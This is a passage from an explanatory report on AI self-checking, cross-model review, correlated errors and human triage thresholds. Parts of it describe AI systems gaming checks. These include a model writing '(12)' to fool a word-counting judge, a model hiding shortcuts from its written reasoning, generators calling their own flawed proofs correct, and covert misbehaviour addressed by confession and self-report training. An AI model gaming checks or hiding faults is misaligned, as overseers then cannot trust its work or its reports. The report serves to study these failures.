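Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and six of the eight verdicts are right. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict gets an adjustment of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every adjustment is zero, so the model learns only from answers it judges correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others.

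To test the result, Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by a different model. Training that rewarded correct verdicts raised the smallest model's share of correct verdicts from 45.6% to 62.3%, and the largest model's from 64.5% to 69.5%. The largest model reached 68.8% when trained only to solve problems, so rewarding verdicts had hardly any advantage at that size. A model can also judge most solutions correctly and still accept a large share of the wrong ones, as earlier examples showed.

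The models also got better at solving problems, although this training never rewarded a correct solution. Across six sets of test problems, the largest model solved 38.4% on average, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training, and used about a quarter as many tokens. A buyer may value that saving more than the better verdicts. When the smallest model's answer was chosen by a vote among many of its attempts, adding its verdicts to the vote raised its score by at most 3.4 points on four of the test sets. That largest gain came on a 30-problem contest, where it amounts to one more problem solved.

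Chen and colleagues did not test larger models or subjects other than mathematics. Their labels come from an answer key that records only final results, so the training rewards a model for approving a correct answer that it reached by faulty reasoning.

### Training without an answer key

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and proof-checking software can't read proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge such proofs. Mathematicians graded the proofs used for training, giving each one 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed.

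The researchers first trained a checker to read a problem and a proof, list any faults and predict the experts' score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and theirs, so it could earn full marks on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing a fault to justify it. To prevent this, the researchers had mathematicians rate the checker's reports, then trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those ratings by judging whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Multiplying the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so some of the rise may come from the checker learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

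The generator had the weakness described in the last two sections. When it wrote a proof and judged it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the checker easily found a flaw. Shao and colleagues then rewarded it for the proof and the self-assessment together:

reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A × M

P is the checker's score for the proof. A is 1 minus the gap between that score and the one the generator gave itself, and M is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. Suppose M is 1 and the generator has written a worthless proof. If the checker catches the flaw, P is 0, and the generator gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting the flaw and nothing for claiming success. If the checker misses it, P is 1, and the generator gets 0.76 for admitting the flaw and 1 for claiming success. A false claim therefore raises the reward by 0.24 when the checker misses the flaw and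 lowers it by 0.24 when the checker catches it, so admitting the flaw gives a higher average reward as long as the checker catches more than half of such flaws.

The threshold was 80% in the last section's invented example, where admitting failure meant losing most of the reward for the work. Here, P does not depend on what the generator writes about its proof.

As the proofs became harder to judge, the researchers automated the labels too. The checker examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed any faults it reported. A proof was labelled correct if the meta-verifier confirmed none of them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure. Repeated checks help with flaws that the checker detects only some of the time. If it has a 30% chance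 of detecting a flaw on each independent reading, eight readings have a 94% chance of detecting it at least once. But if the checker can never detect a proof's only flaw, the proof would be labelled correct, and further training would reinforce the checker's error.

For the hardest contests, the finished model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and examined each proof 64 times, producing 4,096 reports per problem before the first revision. It then revised for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 examinations. Mathematicians graded the results. The model fully solved 20 of 24 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the China Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human scored 90. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 examinations, and on the other problems the model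 usually identified the real faults. This is much better than the self-checks in earlier sections, but four failures are too few for more than a very rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. This much checking costs far more than a few cents.

These results show that a model can learn to judge work that has no answer key. But a proof, like a sudoku, contains nearly everything needed to check it. Training can make a model less lenient and better at using the information it has, but it can't supply missing facts, such as whether a customer paid an invoice. Labels for other kinds of work are also less consistent than those for proofs, so a model trained on verdicts like those in the GDPval study would learn the professionals' disagreements too.

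### Paying for more criticism

A user who can't retrain a model can still run more checks on its work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing so in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. A *harness* is the software that gives an agent its tools and determines when its work is finished. The researchers ran seven coding models on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done by typing commands into a computer, such as setting up a web server. A program graded the results.

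In eight of the arrangements, when the agent tried to finish, the harness reopened the work and prompted the agent to check it again in the same conversation. These self-checks raised the share of tasks solved by 0.7 to 6.0 points on average. The versions that rejected the work outright cost 60% to 76% more than no check. Rechecking also caused Kimi-K2.7-Code to fail a task that it had passed without the recheck, because it tested a website by publishing trial content and left the content there.

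In four other arrangements, a separate critic reviewed the finished work and the agent then revised it. The critic was a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, working in a fresh context, and it could run its own tests but not change anything. These reviews raised scores by 5.9 to 9.5 points and increased the cost by only 13% to 25%. One agent had written a search pattern for a log file, tested it and declared the job done. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed it. Part of the gain therefore came from running new tests, which are an external check, so the result does not show that a model would do as well by rereading its own work.

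Zhang and colleagues then added more rounds, or more critics, to the version that had gained 5.9 points. A single review adds 13% to 25% to the cost of a trial, so a trial without a critic costs between $0.38 and $0.42. The last column shows the extra cost per trial divided by the extra share of tasks solved.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost per trial | Compared with | Cost of each extra task solved |
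|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 56.8% | $0.38 to $0.42 | – | – |
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 | No critic | $0.90 to $1.60 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | One round | $4.80 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | Two rounds | $32 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 | One critic | $7.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 | One critic | $4.80 |

If a person would otherwise do each failed task for $20, the first two rounds are clearly worth paying for, but the next two are not. The half-point gain from the last two is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

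Most of the added cost of repeated rounds is rework. With four rounds, the critic costs about $0.14 of the $0.77 total and the agent costs $0.63, which is $0.21 to $0.25 more than the agent costs with no critic. Four critics reporting at once also cost about $0.14, but the agent revises only once and costs $0.48, so the critique costs more than the rework. A buyer who wants more criticism should therefore usually collect it all before asking for a revision.

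The averages combine models that responded very differently to extra rounds. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Kimi's drop amounts to only about two trials and may be chance, but it gives no reason to run the extra round. Even after four rounds, a third of the tasks failed, and the user can't tell from a higher average which ones.

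### More attempts or more checks

The same money could buy more attempts instead. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for dividing a budget between the two. Suppose a generator makes N attempts at a question and the user takes one at random from those that the checker accepts. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt, with p, t and f defined as before. The second factor is the chance that it accepts at least one of the N attempts. This approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate levels off at the checker's precision.

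Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time, and a check that takes no compute accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A better check accepts only 10% of wrong answers but takes as much compute as an attempt, so the same total compute allows half as many attempts.

| Budget, in attempts | Success with the free check | Success with the better check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 27% |
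| 8 | 65% | 64% |
| 16 | 66% | 77% |

On a small computing budget, the user needs more attempts to have a good chance of getting a correct one. Once the attempts are likely to include a correct one, additional computation is better used to identify it.

The example treats every question as equally hard, which overstates the value of retrying. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B succeeded on 27% of its attempts at a set of competition problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost always failed on a third of the problems.

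A check can even lower the success rate. When each software repair was attempted only once, having a model screen the patches reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some good patches and had no others to replace them. Iyengar counts every rejection as a failure, but a firm that sends rejected patches to a programmer might still prefer the screened set, which should contain fewer bad ones.

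Taking the majority verdict of several model judges helps on some tasks and not on others. Suppose six of eight judges would accept a particular wrong answer. A randomly chosen judge accepts it 75% of the time, but a majority of nine such calls does so 95% of the time, because voting amplifies the more common verdict. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA's science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

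A better generator's errors can be harder to catch, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found with software tests in 2024. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using stricter tests to establish which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Suppose a new generator is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 31% of the wrong ones. A firm that assumed the old 1.5% rate would expect 0.2% of accepted programs to be wrong, but the actual figure would be 3.3%.

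A checker that gives scores is easier to repair than a set of tests, because someone can reset its threshold instead of writing more tests. Iyengar found that, at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from a stronger Llama model than from a weaker one. Resetting the threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, removed the pattern.

Iyengar's method runs a small pilot on questions with known answers to choose how many attempts and checks to use. In the settings studied, its best version came within 0.7 points of the best possible choice, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The pilot needs correct labels, so if the work has no answer key, people must check the pilot answers, and the saving in computation has to cover the cost of those checks.

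A little extra computation helps more when a program can do the checking. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, had software pick out equations as a model wrote them and test each one numerically, which took about 25 milliseconds. If the two sides differed, the software cut the text after that line, added a note that the line was wrong and let the model continue. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 1.4 to 5.6 points in three models, with 6% to 7% more tokens and no extra model call. The improvement came from answers in which the software had found an error. The software can't detect a misread question or a correct calculation from a false premise, so it can supplement but not replace a judgement of the whole solution.

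### Training models to report their own faults

More checking won't help if a model notices a fault and doesn't report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training aimed at this problem. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, OpenAI asked it in a further message for a *confession*, a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether its answer met each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate model scored the confession for honesty. The confession didn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated and admitted it could keep that reward and also earn one for honesty.

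*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might then learn to be honest. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50%. Training will favour the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed 50% of the time. But the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick, so an honest admission should succeed more often. The argument depends on keeping the reward for the work separate from the reward for describing it, as in DeepSeek's training.

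OpenAI tested this with writing tasks that set the number of words in each sentence. The model judging the answers was bad at counting. The model in training learned to write "(12)" after a sentence to make it look 12 words long, and the judge caught fewer and fewer failures. The same judge also scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model reported nearly 100% of its failures.

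OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. A false acceptance rate would instead be the share of violations that the model failed to confess, which is 10% if it broke its instructions in 44% of cases and 40% if it broke them in 11%.

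Almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, in which the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore more useful against misreporting than against the ordinary errors that make up most of a buyer's problem. They also cover only what the report asks about, so, as Barak and colleagues note, a model might answer honestly and still leave out a fault nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests, a monitoring model detected more by reading the original model's reasoning than its confession. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model on a fairly small scale.

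Similar training has worked in other settings. *Spilling the Beans* reports that models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool when it misbehaved covertly, which cut the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

Training can also have the opposite effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them. Google gives this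 as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This was a single accidental run, and it concerned reasoning the model wrote while working, not a report written afterwards. Confessions may not fail in the same way, since they reward admitting faults, which Google's penalty discouraged. But the run does show that a fall in admitted faults can be misleading. Anyone relying on a model's own reports would have to inspect a random sample of its work to learn whether the work had fewer faults or the model was just admitting fewer of them.

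## Whether a second model is an independent check

A user who can't rely on a model to catch or report its own faults can have a different model check its output. A cross-model check costs about as much as a self-check, so its value depends on how many errors the second model misses and whether the first model misses the same ones.

### Two checkers and the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and an output passes only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses a fifth of the errors that got past the first, so 4% get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% get past both and the second check adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between:

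joint misses = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two checkers' false acceptance rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. When both rates are 20%, each square root is 0.4. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.16, or 4.8 points, which raises the share of errors that get past both checkers from 4% to 8.8%. The second checker then catches about 11 of every 20 errors the first misses, instead of the 16 it would catch if their misses were independent.

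The same correlation increases the pair's miss rate by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If each misses only 5% of errors, the pair misses 0.25% when the misses are independent and 1.7%, nearly seven times as many, at a correlation of 0.3. But correlation between false alarms reduces the number of correct outputs the pair rejects, because more of the false alarms fall on the same outputs. If each checker rejects 10% of correct outputs, the pair rejects 19% when the false alarms are independent and 16% at a correlation of 0.3.

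Two checkers' individual miss rates only loosely limit the share of errors that both miss. That share can't exceed the better checker's miss rate. It can be as low as zero unless the two rates add up to more than 100%, in which case it must be at least the excess. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of checkers that miss 10% and 5% of errors. If the misses were independent, both checkers would miss 0.5% of errors, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. A buyer who knows both miss rates still has to find out how much the misses overlap.

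### How alike models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

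Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, so a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, particularly those from the same company.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since an attractive wrong option can mislead people too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. After this adjustment, mistakes still became more alike as models became more capable, including among models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't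 explain most of the agreement.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

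Those models are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixture of tests and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Gorbett and colleagues took 15 open models from five families, with up to 405 billion parameters, and had each pair judge the same true and false claims. They used two kinds of probe to read each model's verdict from its activations. The last two columns of the table show the formula's result for a pair of checkers that each miss 20% of errors.

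| Measurement | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Joint misses, same family | Joint misses, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed tests | 0.53 | 0.46 | 12% | 11% |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 10% | 10% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 10% | 8% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 11% | 10% |

Choosing a checker from a different model family lowers the correlation in every row, but it would reduce joint misses by only a percentage point or two. In Gorbett's own data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs with the first probe. With the second probe, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the different-family pairs did slightly worse.

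A small loss of accuracy is enough to cancel the benefit of using a second checker from a different model family. Suppose the first checker misses 20% of errors. If a second checker from the same family also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.36, then 9.8% of errors get past both. If the second checker comes from a different family and the correlation is 0.26, the same share gets past both when it misses 26%. A buyer should therefore not accept a noticeably weaker checker just because another company made it.

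These figures may not carry over to reviews of real work. Chen's models answered questions instead of checking answers, and Gorbett's judged fixed claims instead of each other's output. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. But self-checks have an additional problem, because the six models in *Verification Mirage* accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

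Measuring how much two models' errors overlap normally requires outputs that people already know to be wrong, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. For example, they ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if both models accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, and the method could show that at least 2% to 11% were false. It can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

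### Adding more models

A buyer might hope that a large panel would make up for the overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

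effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, that would be expected on fewer than one.

People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable minority readings. A panel of models can also do worse than its best member on questions with definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but identifying which one required an answer key.

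With three or more checkers, even the correlation between each pair doesn't determine how often they all miss the same error. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of error, A, B, C and D, and each of three checkers misses two kinds. If the first misses A and B, the second A and C, and the third A and D, then all three miss A, a quarter of all errors. If the first instead misses B and C, the second B and D, and the third C and D, then they never all miss the same error. In both cases, each pair of checkers has exactly one missed kind in common, so the pairwise correlations are identical.

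Chen found that real models resemble the first case more than their correlations suggest. In a larger test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and some of those could have faulty answer keys, which would make every model look wrong.

Extra models can still be useful when their errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program. Those programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In the new experiment, 48 programs written by AI agents passed an initial screening and then ran on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases,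 compared with 115 expected by chance.

Even so, voting greatly reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% had no failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially difficult or ambiguous. Clarifying the specification would have helped with those failures, while adding another programmer or model might not have.

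### When one model reviews another's work

Two experiments come closer to what a buyer would do. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in OpenAI's Codex tool) wrote solutions to 116 competitive programming problems. One of the two models then reviewed each draft and submitted a final version, which could be the unchanged draft. The reviewer could not run the code.

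| Writer | Reviewer | Solutions that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

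When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke 13 working programs and fixed three, so using a different model is not enough to make a review useful. Self-correction carries the same risk of breaking working code. A firm could avoid this by letting the reviewer report faults without replacing the draft.

Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's code. That makes sense if the code already exists, but on these figures a firm starting from scratch should have Claude write it. Claude's unreviewed drafts passed slightly more often than GPT-5.5's reviewed drafts and cost about half as much.

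GPT-5.5's review of its own code produced most of the gain that Claude's review did. *VeriHarness* (2026) suggests why checks by the same model can help. A reviewer can focus on testing one claim at a time, and if it sees several attempts at a task, it can investigate where they differ. An error that appears in every attempt may still go unexamined.

A second model may also add most when the generator is weak. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores an answer by how uncertain a second model is when reading it. For a generator that was right 39% of the time, this score had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88 across three second models, compared with 0.77 for the generator's own uncertainty. For a generator that was right 59% of the time, the second model's uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.82 for the generator's own. This fits the large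 gains Lu and colleagues found from cross-family checks, since many of those checks were on weaker models' work.

Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) asks what a buyer should do with two reviews. The experiment reused 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors from Song's earlier study of fresh contexts, and collected 900 reviews from Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the work, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. One Claude review in a fresh context and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two Claude reviews.

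GPT-5.4 was a stronger reviewer than Claude, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using a different model. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 145 errors for which all the reviews were completed. The mixed pair found 82 and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that is not statistically significant. The lightest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fewer errors on average than Claude did in a fresh context, so switching to a cheap second model could make the review worse.

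The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss about 54 of the same errors. Both missed 65, a correlation of 0.31. This is close to the other measurements, even though the task was very different.

The study has serious weaknesses. It has one author, who excluded 14 failed reviews and a full run of 30 same-conversation reviews whose records might not have been genuine model output. A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, yet 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. The Claude reviews also varied widely, with three runs finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Still, across all the runs, the worst mixed pair found 44.7%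 of the errors, slightly more than the 42.7% found by the best pair of Claude reviews.

A firm with only one model should at least run a second review in a new session. In Song's experiment with planted errors, a second review in the same conversation scored significantly worse than a single review in a new session, with an F1 of 21.7% against 28.6%.

### When each checker relies on the others

The formula for joint misses treats each checker's miss rate as fixed. But a checker may look less carefully if it expects another to catch what it misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors when working alone and 36% when working as a pair. If the correlation between their misses is 0.3, both miss the same 20% of errors, so the buyer pays for two checks but catches no more errors than one checker working alone would.

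Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* and often use it to explain why bystanders in a group may fail to help in an emergency. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for it in teams of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 a patient, and no program could do both. Either a single agent did all the work or a manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model.

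The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the problem doesn't simply grow with capability.

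The agents could check their work, because the same model did so when it worked alone. In teams, they were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The link was much weaker for the recommender. The language model that labelled these behaviours in the transcripts also had access to each program's final result, which may have influenced its labels.

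Adding reviewers did not reliably solve the problem, whether the coders reviewed each other, the manager reviewed everyone, or each coder had a separate reviewer. Telling the reviewers to look for safety problems did not reliably solve it either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it.

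Srinivasan and colleagues studied a choice between safety and cost rather than the detection of ordinary mistakes, and they used only Claude models. Their results therefore don't show how much a typical checker's miss rate rises when it works alongside others. They do suggest that a buyer should test checkers in the arrangement they will work in, and should make one of them responsible for the finished product.

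### How much false confidence

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, a buyer who assumes their misses are independent expects 4% of errors to get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, about 9% get past both, which is roughly twice what the buyer expects but still less than the 20% that one checker would miss.

Agreement in a large panel can be much more misleading. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is roughly one error in 11 verdicts. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have made about one error in 10,000 unanimous verdicts.

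The claim that AI checking AI creates false confidence is well supported if it means that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. The stronger claim, that such checks usually leave a buyer worse off, has much less support. Reviews made the results worse when GPT-5.5 rewrote Claude's working code, but Claude's review of GPT-5.5's code removed many errors, and so did taking a majority vote of three programs.

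The harm implied by Catalini and colleagues' factor κ would require changes in behaviour, because shared errors alone could not cause it. The team experiments show that agents can become less careful when they share work, but none of these studies measured how people respond when models approve each other's output.

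## How much human checking a machine check can save

Most firms can run the cheaper machine check on every output and use its scores to decide which outputs a person reviews, which is called *triage*. The saving depends on the *review burden*, the share of outputs that a person must still inspect to keep the remaining errors below a set limit.

### Setting a threshold

The simplest score for triage is the model's own stated confidence. The reviewer starts with the outputs with the lowest confidence and works upwards until few enough errors remain. Nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so the firm has to choose the stopping point using outputs that people have already checked.

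Suppose people check 200 outputs. The 120 with the highest confidence scores include one error, and the next output, which scores 0.85, is also wrong. A firm that tolerates errors in 1% of accepted outputs could set its threshold just above 0.85, accept 60% of outputs and review the rest. But that threshold is fitted to the errors in this sample, and in the next 200 outputs a mistake might score 0.95. The firm therefore needs a second checked sample to test the threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds that nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the second sample's errors, because that sample would then no longer test it.

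### Six kinds of financial document

Ahuja used this method in July 2026 to measure review burden on six tasks: extracting fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under EU rules, summarising filings, and comparing fees and terms. Four models did each task with three versions of a tool, giving 72 configurations. The plain version only did the task. The second version also cited its sources and stated its confidence, and the third then reread its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja set each threshold on half of the cases, then tested on the other half whether errors stayed at or below 1% of elements (single items, such as one field).

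| Version of the tool | Review burden with hindsight | Review burden on the test half | Configurations within the error limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 40% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-verification | 47% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Error exceeded the tolerance in four of 20 configurations with self-verification and in three of 20 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. These counts don't support Ahuja's claim that self-verification is "the only configuration that fails to hold the error tolerance". The claim might hold for the average error across configurations, which the paper doesn't report.

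Self-verification took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool, but that amounts to only 12 seconds. If it really cut the review burden from 49% to 44%, it would save about 50 human checks per 1,000 elements, or $1,000 at $20 each. But 44% is lower than the 47% that Ahuja calculates with hindsight, which should be the least review that keeps errors within the limit. Unless the test cases happened to be easier, some of the saving came from letting too many errors through.

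The plain tool has a 100% burden because the rule is that a reviewer with no confidence scores must check everything. But every model and version extracted the fund fields without error, so a firm that knew this from an audit could skip most of that review without any scores. Easy work may also explain much of the saving in the other two rows, since stated confidence did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.65.

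The sample is also small for such a strict limit. Ahuja, the paper's only author, scored 5,093 elements, or about 71 per configuration, including three runs of each case. Half of that is about 35 elements, and one accepted error in 35 is an error rate of nearly 3%. A typical configuration therefore passed only if it accepted no errors, and 35 correct elements are too few to establish that the true error rate is below 1%.

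### Larger and stricter tests

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, used a much larger dataset of 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the fields were correct. Gurram wanted at most 10% of the accepted fields to be wrong. A small statistical model scored each field using signals such as Claude's stated confidence, how consistent its answers were over three attempts, and whether the value appeared on the receipt. Gurram then split the receipts into calibration and test halves in 40 different ways.

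The usual method picks the lowest threshold that meets the error limit in the calibration half, but this threshold often exceeded the limit in the test half. One reason is that fields on the same receipt tend to be wrong together, so 100 fields carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. Another is overfitting. When Gurram fitted the scoring model and the threshold to the same fields, the system accepted 42% of fields, but 12.7% of the accepted fields were wrong, and the system exceeded the error limit in 95% of the splits.

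Tied scores are also a problem, because a threshold must accept or reject all outputs with the same score together. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found that a small model's stated confidence took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. Lowering the threshold by one step could therefore let through many more answers, both good and bad.

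After fixing the overfitting, Gurram's system accepted 32% of fields with an average error rate of 9.6%. But it still exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits, as one would expect from a method that aims for an average just under the limit. A firm that wants 90% confidence of staying within the limit has to accept less:

| What the method provides | Fields accepted | Review burden |
|---|---|---|
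| Errors within 10% on average | 32% | 68% |
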